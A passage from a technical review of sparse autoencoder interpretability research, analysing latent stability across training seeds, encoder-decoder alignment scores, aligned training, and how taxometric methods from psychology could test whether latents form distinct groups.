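Rotation within the plane is unlikely to be the whole explanation for that figure. If four latents are spaced evenly around a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which gives a cosine of at least 0.707, enough to count as a match. The SAEs must have had very few latents in the plane, spaced them unevenly, or mixed the plane's features with others. But in a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, rotation alone can easily push every cosine below 0.7. The artificial data show that features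 sharing a small subspace can be hard to recover individually, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

There is also some evidence that unstable directions are useful. The researchers pooled latents from many runs, built a new SAE from those with the highest reappearance rates and trained it briefly. During this training, some of its latents moved toward directions with lower rates. Training would probably not have moved them there if those directions contributed nothing to the reconstruction.

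### The size of the lower group depends on the recipe

As with firing frequency and crosscoder norms, changing the training procedure changes the split. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each:

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
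| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty, which produced the false chat-only latents in crosscoders, almost eliminates the unstable group here but worsens reconstruction. Reconstruction accuracy alone does not determine how many latents are unstable, since JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

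Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs to about 8% at 10 billion tokens, where it plateaued. If these latents were just slow to converge, the share should have kept falling. The effect of dictionary size varied between models, so no single figure for the unstable share would describe SAEs in general. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, while in layer 7 of Pythia 160M it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%.

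The choice of which latents to count also matters. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M. Among live latents, the average MCS across seeds rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. When both encoder and decoder had to match, the shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%.

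But the penalty left most latents dead. In the SAEs with 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained live, by a criterion based on the cosine between encoder and decoder. The number of strictly shared latents rose from fewer than 330 to about 600. Counting only live latents in the denominator accounts for a further, nearly tenfold rise in the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not test this by training an SAE with 1,700 latents and no penalty.

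### Runs that start from the same place

A high MCS between two runs is evidence that the data determine a latent only if the runs could have learned different latents. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that this condition failed in a case involving archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025. These SAEs restrict every decoder direction to a weighted average of fixed reference points, which are the centres of clusters in the activations, with an optional small correction. Fel and colleagues reported that archetypal SAEs agreed better across runs than ordinary ones and attributed the improvement to the restriction.

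However, every run used the same cluster centres as its initial decoder directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training. To separate the two possible causes, Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same initial directions. The table shows the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between matched latents, where lower values mean closer agreement.

| SAE and starting directions | DINOv2 (images) | Pythia 160M (text) |
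|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared | 0.068 | 0.112 |

When training runs started from the same initialization, ordinary SAEs agreed better across runs than archetypal ones did. The archetypal restriction was not needed for this agreement and seems to have reduced it.

Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs random starting directions and tracked the distance between runs on Pythia. The distance began at about 0.88, close to the 0.87 that the chance formula gives for 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and fell to 0.35 after 50 million tokens. For ordinary SAEs it fell to 0.17. They call this convergence from different starting points stabilization, and agreement at the end of training stability. Only stabilization shows that training on the data moves separate runs toward the same solution. The experiments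 covered one layer of a language model and one class of images, so the archetypal restriction might still help in other settings.

Shared starting points are easy to overlook in published SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every SAE in this large public collection for the Gemma 2 models used the same random seed. They warn that earlier success in matching Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers probably depended on the shared seed.

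A shared seed could also create an upper peak directly. If two runs start from the same weights and a latent is never updated in either, its direction is the same in both and its MCS is exactly 1. Such latents would appear among the best matches in the histogram even though training never changed them. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this by varying the starting weights, but they gave every run the same data in the same order, so their reappearance rates don't show how much data order matters.

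### Cosines between directions with a common part

Cosines can also be high because all the directions in both dictionaries share a component. Language-model activations often have a mean far from zero, and directions that include this mean are similar to one another whatever else they represent. Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.362 between the cluster centres of Pythia's activations, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. For DINOv2, the average fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

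A simple model shows how this shifts an MCS histogram. Let each direction consist of a shared unit vector $u$ and an individual unit vector $v_i$ at right angles to it:

$$d_i = \sqrt{a}\,u + \sqrt{1-a}\,v_i$$

The cosine between two such directions is

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = a + (1-a)\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

If the individual parts are unrelated, their cosines average zero and the full directions have an average cosine of $a$. With $a = 0.362$, the best match among 4,096 such directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.45, compared with 0.13 when $a = 0$. A threshold of 0.7 is also easier to reach, because the individual parts need a cosine of only 0.53.

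Uncentred directions therefore move the lower peak to the right and squeeze the whole distribution toward 1. If a lower group scores well above the random baseline, as Paulo and Belrose's does, a component shared by all the latents could account for part of the difference. The average cosine between all pairs of latents is a way to check this. If it is clearly above zero, the null distribution needs to include the shared component. This correction matters most for dictionaries that start from uncentred data. An SAE with a shared bias can store the mean activation in that bias, so its latents can represent departures from the mean.

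### Matching directions without matching behaviour

Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two examples that latents' decoder directions and firing patterns can disagree completely. In the first, activations vary in strength along one direction, and one latent fires when the strength is 2 or less while another fires when it is above 2. Both latents write in the same direction, and together they reconstruct every activation exactly, but they never fire together. In the second, two perpendicular components always appear in equal strength, and a separate latent writes each one. These latents always fire together, although their directions are perpendicular.

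The two measures disagreed widely in a small experiment on real SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with 64 latents each on a model of children's stories. Only 1.1% of latents had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with a latent from another run. But 29% had an activation similarity of at least 0.7 with a latent from another run on stories about families, and 31% did on stories about animals. However, the 0.7 threshold is not equally strict for the two measures. A quarter of the latents fire on each token, so two unrelated latents with typical firing rates would already have an activation similarity of about 0.25.

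Decoder cosine and activation similarity agree better in larger SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that for pairs of GPT-2 latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine accounts for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), several methods for finding directions in an image model had the same consistency ranking whether the researchers matched latents by decoder or by activations. Decoder cosine therefore seems reasonable for comparing whole methods and identifying close matches. But an individual latent with a low MCS could still have a counterpart that fires on the same inputs.

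A stricter test is whether two matched latents have the same effect on the model. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent's contribution from an image model, then separately removed that of its match, a latent learned in another run. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches, or when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

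A cosine of 0.7 is too low to expect a pass. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine of a pair, $\rho$ the cosine between their activations over all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall activation strengths. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first latent's contribution, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

The error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. For a pair with $c = 0.7$ that fires in perfect proportion ($\rho = 1$), the error is at least 0.51, about twice the 0.25 that Li allows. The error can be as low as 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. This formula applies at the layer where the latents write, while Li's test measures the model's output. But applying the 0.25 limit at that layer correctly predicted the test's outcome for at least 98.7% of pairs in the first set of test images.

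When Li fitted a rule that used only directions, the best cut-offs were 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine. Many latents that count as reproducible at a threshold of 0.7 would therefore not be interchangeable in an experiment that removes them.

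## Agreement between encoder and decoder

The distribution of the alignment score, $a_i = e_i \cdot d_i$, also has two peaks. Brzozowski and Chung treat the latents under the lower peak as artifacts, and their training method prevents low scores. The two peaks are real enough to need an explanation, but the case for calling the low-scoring latents artifacts is incomplete. The best evidence for the new method comes from measures other than the score.

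### Why the score is an inner product

Lengthening a latent's encoder and shortening its decoder by the same factor leaves the alignment score unchanged, because the factors cancel. The reconstruction also stays the same if the bias grows by the same factor as the encoder. The training loss Brzozowski and Chung use doesn't change either, because its sparsity penalty multiplies each response by the length of the decoder direction.

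The cosine between the encoder and decoder directions is also unchanged by this rescaling, but it does not reflect some changes that affect the latent's output. If only the encoder shrinks to a tenth of its length, a latent with no bias writes a tenth of what it should. The score then falls from 1 to 0.1, but the cosine does not change.

A score near zero can therefore mean that the encoder vector is either very short or nearly orthogonal to the decoder vector. Brzozowski and Chung describe the low-scoring latents as nearly orthogonal, but the score alone is not enough to show this.

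### The histograms and the correlations

The histograms come from three publicly available SAEs, for Pythia 70M, the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and Gemma 2 2B. Each histogram has one group of latents near 1 and another near 0. Brzozowski and Chung say that the pattern holds across all modern SAE architectures, but three SAEs are limited evidence for such a broad claim. They report no dip test, mixture fit or estimate of the share of latents in each group.

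A dip test would be easy to run because the weights are public and computing the score requires no text. The Gemma SAE has 4,096 latents, so the margin of error for the dip would be about 0.02 if the scores were independent. A tight lower group containing 10% of the latents would produce a dip of about 0.05.

Brzozowski and Chung also report that the alignment score correlates at 0.65 with MCS and at 0.32 with an automatic interpretability score. These figures come from ReLU SAEs trained on the second layer of a Pythia model, not from the three SAEs in the histograms. Low alignment scores may mean the same thing in both sets of SAEs, but these correlations don't show that they do.

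The argument that low-scoring latents are artifacts has three premises:

1. Latents fall into two groups, one with scores near 1 and one with scores near 0.
2. A latent that works properly has a score of about 1.
3. A latent with a score near or below 0 is uninterpretable noise.

### Does a working latent have to score 1?

Brzozowski and Chung support the second premise with a toy model. It has one latent, one training activation $x$ in two dimensions, no biases and no sparsity penalty. Perfect reconstruction requires

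$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(e \cdot x)\,d$$

so $x$ must lie along the decoder direction. Writing $x = \alpha d$ with $\alpha$ positive gives $\alpha d = \alpha (e \cdot d)\,d$, and therefore $e \cdot d = 1$.

The toy model's result depends on its simplifications. If the latent has a bias $\beta$, the condition becomes $\alpha a + \beta = \alpha$, which any score can satisfy with the right bias. For example, a latent with a score of 0 and a bias of $\alpha$ reconstructs the single activation perfectly. But if the same direction appears at two different strengths, only a score of 1 with no bias reconstructs both. The conclusion is therefore reasonable for a lone latent whose direction varies in strength.

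Shrinkage from an L1 penalty changes the score only a little. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, consider a single feature that is either absent or present with strength 1. For a latent without a bias, an L1 coefficient of 0.2 would lower the best score from 1 to 0.9.

Other latents matter more. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive a condition that covers them. Measure the activation from the SAE's shared bias and write it as the sum of what all the latents write, $\sum_j z_j d_j$, plus a reconstruction error $r$. Applying the encoder of an active latent $i$ to this sum and rearranging gives

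$$(1 - a_i)\,z_i = \sum_{j \ne i} (e_i \cdot d_j)\,z_j + b_i + e_i \cdot r$$

The sum on the right is cross-talk, the response that other latents' directions cause in latent $i$. In the toy model, the whole right-hand side is zero, so the score must be 1. In a real SAE, the score can take any value that balances the equation.

To see how far cross-talk can lower the score, suppose that each encoder points along its decoder but can have any length, and that the latents have no biases. Let the decoder directions have length one. If the latents' responses are the best possible for the decoder, Costa and Tolooshams's condition gives

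$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + C_i/Z_i}$$

where $Z_i$ is the latent's average response when it fires and $C_i$ is the average of $\sum_{j \ne i}(d_i \cdot d_j)z_j$ on the same tokens. The score is 0.5 when $C_i$ equals $Z_i$, but a score of 0.1 requires $C_i$ to be nine times as large as $Z_i$. In SAEs that Costa and Tolooshams trained under these restrictions on Pythia 160M, the learned encoder lengths followed the formula well. Ordinary interference can therefore spread healthy latents over a range of scores below 1. It is a less likely explanation for a large group near 0.

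### Interference and the direction of the encoder

In most SAEs the encoder can also point in a different direction from the decoder, and interference gives it a reason to. Take two latents with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the first encoder were a copy of its decoder, every unit that the second latent wrote would add 0.6 to the first latent's response. The encoder $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$ avoids this:

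$$e_1 \cdot d_1 = 1, \qquad e_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0$$

The first latent now detects its own direction exactly and does not respond to the other. Its alignment score is 1, but the cosine between its encoder and decoder is only 0.8. Costa and Tolooshams show that the same solution exists for any set of active latents whose decoder directions are linearly independent. A trained SAE can only approximate this solution because it uses one encoder for many different sets. In their SAEs with separate encoders and decoders, pairs of latents that often fired strongly together tended to have overlapping decoders, but one latent's encoder hardly responded to the other's decoder.

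Large differences between a latent's encoder and decoder directions are common. Nanda found a median cosine of 0.5 between the two among latents outside the ultralow-frequency cluster. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average of 0.57 for an SAE trained on embeddings of computer science abstracts. In that SAE, the cosine was slightly lower for latents that resembled another latent, as expected from interference. Liu and Deng's *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports averages of about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma 2 9B and 0.55 in early layers, and considerably lower values for Llama 3.1 8B.

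This is a good argument against requiring the two directions to coincide, but a weaker objection to Brzozowski and Chung's score. A latent whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.5 can still have an alignment score of 1 if the encoder vector is long enough.

### Dead latents and the lower peak

Failed training explains a peak at 0 more easily than interference does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the decoder directions of the ultralow-frequency latents as indistinguishable from random. The latents share an encoder direction that puts almost all its weight on neurons that are only weakly active throughout the data. Subtracting the SAE's shared bias makes the input from these neurons nearly constant, so encoder weights of the opposite sign act as an extra negative bias. Anthropic hypothesizes that the L1 penalty suppressed the latents before they learned a useful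 decoder direction.

Such latents must have scores centred on 0. If an encoder has length $L$ and the decoders are random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions, the scores have standard deviation $L/\sqrt{n}$, which is $0.044L$ in the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied. A centre of 0 fits their observation that the rare latents' scores scattered on both sides of zero.

Dead latents alone could produce a second peak. Brzozowski and Chung report that about 20% of latents are dead in standard ReLU SAEs with around 4,000 latents. They do not show the alignment histograms with dead and rare latents removed, so the lower peak may just reflect the split in firing frequency.

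A dead latent's score also depends on how its weights were initialized. A latent that ReLU silences from the first step receives no gradient from the reconstruction. If its encoder started as a copy of a unit-length decoder, its score stays at 1, which puts it in the upper peak without it having learned anything. If its encoder and decoder started as unrelated random directions, its score stays near 0.

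Whether rarely firing latents produce the lower peak can be tested by counting each latent's firings on a large sample of text, removing those that never or almost never fire, and plotting the alignment scores of the rest. If the lower peak disappears, the score can still be used to find many failed latents without running any text, but it doesn't show that the latents in regular use come in two kinds. If the lower peak remains, the latents still in it need another explanation.

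Results from other SAEs hint at the first outcome. After excluding the ultralow-frequency latents, Nanda described a large peak in the cosines near 0.5 and perhaps another near 0.75, but none near 0. The cosine is zero exactly when the alignment score is zero, so a large group of perpendicular latents should have produced a peak there. The embedding SAEs had no dead latents at the end of training, yet their encoders and decoders still differed considerably. Some disagreement is therefore normal in working latents, though complete disagreement may mostly be a sign of failure.

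### Are the low-scoring latents noise?

The correlation with MCS adds less support than its size suggests. A dead latent, one that never learned a useful decoder direction, will usually have both a low alignment score and a poor match in another dictionary. Suppose 20% of latents are dead and average 3.4 standard deviations below the others on both scores. Even if the two scores are unrelated within each group, their overall correlation is 0.65. The published correlation could therefore come entirely from dead latents, or from a steady relation across the whole dictionary.

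Interpretability bears more directly on whether latents are noise, and its correlation with encoder-decoder alignment is only 0.32, which accounts for about 10% of the variation in a linear relation. If both scores followed bell curves, with interpretability rising gradually with alignment on average and no separate groups, about 28% of the latents in the lowest tenth by alignment would still be more interpretable than the median latent.

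Brzozowski and Chung's data do not show that latents with low alignment scores are generally uninterpretable, even if latents fall into two groups. If a fifth of latents shared one low alignment score and the rest shared one high score, a correlation of 0.32 between alignment and interpretability would mean that the groups' average interpretability differed by 0.84 standard deviations. If interpretability scores were normally distributed within each group, about one in five low-alignment latents would be more interpretable than the average high-alignment latent. The true relation may be stronger, because noise in the interpretability scores weakens the correlation.

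A latent can also have a clear meaning in only its encoder or only its decoder. Liu and Deng looked for latents whose encoder responds to a coherent set of input tokens, and for latents whose decoder makes a coherent set of output tokens more likely. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they found many of the first kind and almost none of the second. Late layers showed the reverse. A language model's judgments of the token lists largely matched this classification. The study compares layers rather than latents with high and low alignment scores, but it shows why a mismatch between encoder and decoder need not be noise.

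In principle, a latent can score exactly 0 even when reconstruction is perfect, so a score of 0 doesn't prove that the latent has failed. In Suvorikova and colleagues' example, two perpendicular components always appear in equal strength. One latent could detect the first component and write the second, while another latent writes the first. Together they would reconstruct both components correctly, although the first latent never responds to the direction it writes. A sparsity penalty would favour a single latent that writes both components, so latents that detect one and write the other are probably uncommon. The example therefore doesn't explain a peak containing a large share of a dictionary.

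### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung's method, aligned training, makes every alignment score equal to 1 throughout training. Instead of learning the encoder direction directly, it learns a free vector $A_i$ and adds a multiple of the decoder direction:

$$e_i = A_i + \frac{1 - A_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\,d_i$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $d_i$ gives $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$. The formula moves $A_i$ to the nearest point where the score is 1. The method leaves the decoder and biases unconstrained and adds no hyperparameters.

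The invented latent from the first section has decoder $(0.6, 0.8)$ and encoder $(0.8, -0.6)$, so its score is 0. If the old encoder becomes $A_i$, the formula adds one copy of the decoder, and the new encoder is $(1.4, 0.2)$. The new score is $0.84 + 0.16 = 1$, but the latent still responds to the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ as strongly as to its own decoder direction.

The directions can disagree far more than this. If $A_i$ is $(8, -6)$, the new encoder is $(8.6, -5.2)$. Its score is still 1, but its cosine with the decoder is only 0.1. Aligned training fixes how strongly a latent responds to its own direction, but not to other directions.

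Every latent in an aligned SAE scores 1 before training begins, so the lower peak disappears whether or not the latents improve. A latent that later dies still scores 1, whereas in an ordinary SAE a low score might have identified it as a failure. Optimizing the score may remove some faults, but the score can no longer detect those that remain.

Brzozowski and Chung object to archetypal SAEs because agreement that the set-up guarantees is "the absence of a test". By their own standard, the new alignment histogram is not evidence for aligned training, which has to be judged on other measurements.

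### Independent evidence for aligned training

In their main experiments, Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens and dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They compared aligned and standard SAEs at similar numbers of active latents per token. For ReLU SAEs, aligned training improved reconstruction on both models, at all three dictionary sizes and four strengths of the sparsity penalty. For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, they report improvements at low sparsity. An aligned SAE trained on Gemma with 500 million tokens also outperformed published SAEBench checkpoints on reconstruction.

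Aligned training also reduced dead latents to nearly zero. The constraint does not guarantee this, because a sufficiently negative bias can still keep a latent with a score of 1 from activating. With p-annealing alone, which gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to counting active latents, only about 73% of latents stayed alive. Adding aligned training raised the share to nearly 100% and usually improved reconstruction, although p-annealing alone was slightly better on one measure at the highest sparsity levels.

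Much of the improvement in reconstruction may come from having fewer dead latents, which leaves more of the dictionary in use. In that case, aligned training would be a good way to reduce dead latents, but the improvement would not show that low-scoring latents in regular use had been harmful. Comparing aligned and standard SAEs with the same number of live latents would help separate the two effects.

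Dead latents also affect the comparison across seeds. On Gemma, aligned TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents agreed better between runs than standard ones did, as measured by average MCS, and the difference appeared early in training. Suppose that live latents average 0.7 and that a fifth of the dictionary is dead, with a chance-level average of 0.09. The overall average is then 0.58. Reviving the dead latents so that they match as well as the others would raise it to 0.70 without making any already-live latent more reproducible. Reporting agreement for live latents alone would show whether aligned training does more than revive dead ones.

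Tying the weights, which makes the encoder a copy of the decoder, also reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse, while aligned training improved both. The two directions apparently do better when they can differ, which agrees with the interference argument and counts against Brzozowski and Chung's intuition that they should agree. Costa and Tolooshams's results suggest why tying makes reconstruction worse. With tied, unit-length weights and no bias, the main way to prevent cross-talk is to push the decoders of latents that fire together toward right angles, even if overlapping directions would describe the activations better.

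The remaining test is spurious correlation removal, a SAEBench task that measures whether an SAE separates two related concepts. Researchers train a classifier to predict, for example, a person's profession from data in which profession is correlated with gender. They set the latents that carry gender information to zero and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. With the largest dictionaries, aligned training did better on Pythia at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard training did slightly better up to about 110 active latents per token, and aligned training did better by a growing margin above that.

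Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be more selective about which latents it activates. The Gemma result suggests the opposite, since an SAE with more active latents is less selective. The slight disadvantage also occurs at numbers of active latents that researchers often use. For example, the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared had between 32 and 93 active latents per token.

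These results do not measure whether the latents of an aligned SAE are easier to interpret. Automatic interpretability scores were part of the evidence against low-scoring latents, but Brzozowski and Chung report none for aligned SAEs. A direct test would use the same judge to score live latents from aligned and standard SAEs with the same number of active latents per token.

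## Showing that two groups differ in kind

The correlations of alignment with MCS and interpretability could come from two populations of features or from a steady relation across the whole dictionary. To find out which, a researcher has to track a second measurement across the whole range of the score.

### A step or a slope

Suppose that the alignment scores of 10,000 latents have two peaks, and that a researcher also has an automatic interpretability score for each latent. If there are two populations, and alignment only indicates which one a latent belongs to, interpretability should be nearly flat within each group and jump at the boundary. If a single continuous property drives both scores, interpretability should rise steadily. These invented averages show the two patterns:

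| Alignment score | Latents | Interpretability, two populations | Interpretability, one continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 1,600 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Above 0.8 | 4,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Comparing the averages of the two groups hardly helps to tell the cases apart, because latents above 0.6 score higher than those below 0.4 by 0.20 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. The difference between the cases is in the second and fourth rows, where a step has already levelled off and a slope has not. This difference is easy to detect in a dictionary of this size. If individual interpretability scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, the average of 1,000 latents has a standard error of about 0.004.

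Impairment in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a real example of a slope. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, cite a study in which impairment rose continuously with symptom severity, with no sign of a threshold.

The evidence on reappearance rates cannot show whether the properties of latents change abruptly or gradually as the rate rises, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the two ends of the range. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, and GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from the explanation alone with an accuracy of 0.88. But if stability followed a single bell curve and the explanations tracked it with a correlation of 0.7, a classifier tested on equal numbers of latents from the bottom 10% and the top 52% would still be right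 about 87% of the time. Measuring the latents with rates between 0.05 and 0.95 in the same way would supply the missing data.

Overlap between the two groups' scores blurs a step in the second measurement, because the average at any given score mixes the groups' values in proportion to their shares of the latents there. For two normal groups of equal size and spread whose means are three standard deviations apart, one group's share falls from 90% to 10% over about 1.5 standard deviations, so the step is still visible. When the means are two standard deviations apart, the same fall takes about 2.2 standard deviations, which is more than the distance between the means, and the step looks much like a slope.

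A single population can also produce a step if the second measurement has a built-in threshold, as reappearance rates do. The second measurement should therefore be able to change gradually.

When a split comes only from the score's formula, a second measurement tends to change least across the valley and most under the peaks, which is the opposite of a step. One example is a share whose log-odds follow a single bell curve, with a second measurement that rises in proportion to the log-odds. Moving the share from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the log-odds by 0.4, while moving it from 0.89 to 0.99 changes them by 2.5.

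Distinct populations can vary internally. De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005), in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, require categories to be internally homogeneous and qualitatively different from each other, but they treat being category-like as a matter of degree. A mild slope within each group is compatible with two populations if the jump between them is much larger than the slopes would predict.

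### Meehl's taxometric method

The psychologist Paul Meehl developed a test that works even when the groups overlap. In *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion* (1965), he asked whether some psychiatric patients belonged to a distinct group, which he called schizotypes, when no single symptom could identify its members. He called such a group a taxon, a class that exists in nature, typically because its members share a cause such as a germ or a gene.

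The method needs three scores, or indicators, that differ on average between the groups but are unrelated within each group. Sort the cases by one indicator, cut them into slices, and compute the covariance of the other two in each slice. Suppose that a share $q$ of a slice belongs to group A, and let the groups' average scores on the two remaining indicators be $x_A, y_A$ and $x_B, y_B$. Because the indicators are uncorrelated within a group, the average of the product $xy$ is $x_A y_A$ in group A and $x_B y_B$ in group B. The covariance in the slice is the average product minus the product of the averages:

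$$q\,x_A y_A + (1-q)\,x_B y_B - \big[q x_A + (1-q)x_B\big]\big[q y_A + (1-q)y_B\big]$$

which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{cov} = q(1-q)(x_A - x_B)(y_A - y_B)$$

All the covariance comes from mixing the groups, so it is largest in slices where they are equally mixed and zero in slices that contain only one group. If the mean differences are 0.4 and 0.3, the covariance is $0.25 \times 0.12 = 0.03$ at $q = 0.5$ and $0.09 \times 0.12 = 0.011$ at $q = 0.1$. If the three scores are instead jointly normal and come from a single continuum, the covariance is the same in every slice.

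Ruscio (2015) illustrates the method with men and women. A researcher would sort them by height, then compute the covariance of voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues within each tenth of the sample. The tallest and shortest tenths consist mostly of one sex, so the covariance should be small there and largest in between. In the US survey of people in their twenties, the sexes would be equally mixed at about 66.7 inches. The method could find the two groups even though the distribution of height has only one peak.

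The curve also gives the size of the groups. The product of the mean differences is four times the peak of 0.03, or 0.12. A slice with a covariance of 0.0108 must have $q(1-q) = 0.09$, so $q$, the share of its cases that belong to one group, is 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which side of the peak the slice lies. The peak marks the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest cases.

### What happened as the method improved

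For decades, researchers judged these curves by eye, comparing them with idealized examples. In 2007, John Ruscio and colleagues introduced a stricter comparison. They simulated one dataset with two groups and another with a continuum, and gave both the same sample size, score distributions and correlations as the real data. Their comparison curve fit index (CCFI) runs from 0, when the real curve looks like the simulated continuum, to 1, when it looks like the simulated groups. Researchers usually treat values from 0.45 to 0.55 as ambiguous.

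Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2011), in *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology*, reviewed 311 findings from 177 articles. The original researchers had reported a taxon in 38.9% of them, but newer and stronger studies did so much less often. After adjusting for study age, study quality and other factors, the reviewers estimated the true rate at 14%.

*Dimensions over categories*, a larger review by Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, covered 502 findings. Studies without simulated comparison data found a taxon 57.8% of the time, and studies with it found one 16.7% of the time. The difference was largest for schizotypy, the condition for which Meehl invented the method. A taxon appeared in 29 of 33 schizotypy findings without simulated data, but in only one of 11 with it. Biological sex came out as a taxon in replicated findings, which shows that the method does not reject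 every category.

The 317 average CCFI values in this review themselves have two peaks, with 76% below the ambiguous range, 17% above it and only 8% inside. This pattern is not enough to conclude that psychological traits come in two kinds, because the index divides one distance by the sum of two, and such a formula can create two peaks by itself.

The method has several known ways to fail:

- **Merged samples.** Toffalini and colleagues simulated a single continuous trait with three indicators. They drew 1,000 people from the whole population and added 1,000 from the top 1%. The median CCFI was 0.88, and none of the 1,000 simulated data sets gave a value below 0.80. Without the added group the median was 0.47. Merging also fooled mixture fits, which consistently chose two components.
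- **Correlation within groups.** If the indicators are related within a group, the covariance no longer measures only the mixing.
- **Skewed indicators.** With a long tail, the covariance can rise toward one end of the range and suggest a small group there.
- **Rare groups.** Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, recommend at least 300 cases, with at least 50 cases and 10% of the total in the smaller group. They also recommend group means at least 1.25 standard deviations apart. A large dictionary can partly make up for a low percentage, because the number of cases in the group matters more.

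Merging is a serious problem in practice. In the studies of autism, ADHD and language disorders that Toffalini and colleagues reviewed, 20 of 31 analyses with evident or suspected merging found a taxon, compared with 8 of 54 without it. A researcher could easily make the same mistake with latents. Interpretability scores take a lot of resources to compute, so a researcher might score only the highest- and lowest-scoring latents, but this removes the middle of the continuum and makes the remainder look like two groups. Pooling latents from two differently trained SAEs can also create the appearance of two groups. A random sample from one dictionary avoids both problems.

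### Applying the method to latents

Three of the scores seem well suited to the method. An analyst could sort the latents by alignment score, divide them into slices of 1,000, and compute the covariance of MCS and interpretability in each slice. With the mean differences above, the covariance would be close to zero under each peak of the alignment histogram and rise to 0.03 where the two groups were equally mixed. If MCS and interpretability have standard deviations of about 0.25 and 0.2, the standard error in each slice is about 0.002, small enough to show the rise. The published correlations between alignment and the other two scores cannot replace this calculation, because they average over all the slices.

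However, the alignment score and MCS both depend on the latent's decoder direction, so anything that disturbs that direction can change both. Suppose all directions have length one, every working latent's encoder points exactly along its feature, and the other dictionary contains the feature's direction. If training leaves the decoder at an angle $\theta$ from the feature, the alignment score and MCS both equal $\cos\theta$. The two scores are then perfectly correlated within the working group, whereas Ruscio and Wang recommend a correlation of at most about 0.30.

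If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the covariances within the two groups, the covariance in a slice becomes

$$\mathrm{cov} = q(1-q)(x_A-x_B)(y_A-y_B) + q\,c_A + (1-q)\,c_B$$

Suppose group A is the working latents, with $\cos\theta$ spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so that $c_A$ is 0.021, and suppose $c_B$ is zero. If the latents are sorted by interpretability and the mean differences again multiply to 0.12, the covariance peaks where 59% of the latents are working, rather than at an equal mixture. A worse problem is that a single population could produce a false peak in the middle simply because decoders vary more among moderately interpretable latents than among the others.

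Sorting the latents by alignment does not solve the problem. Within the working group, slices with higher alignment scores would also have higher MCS, so the difference between the groups' averages would vary between slices.

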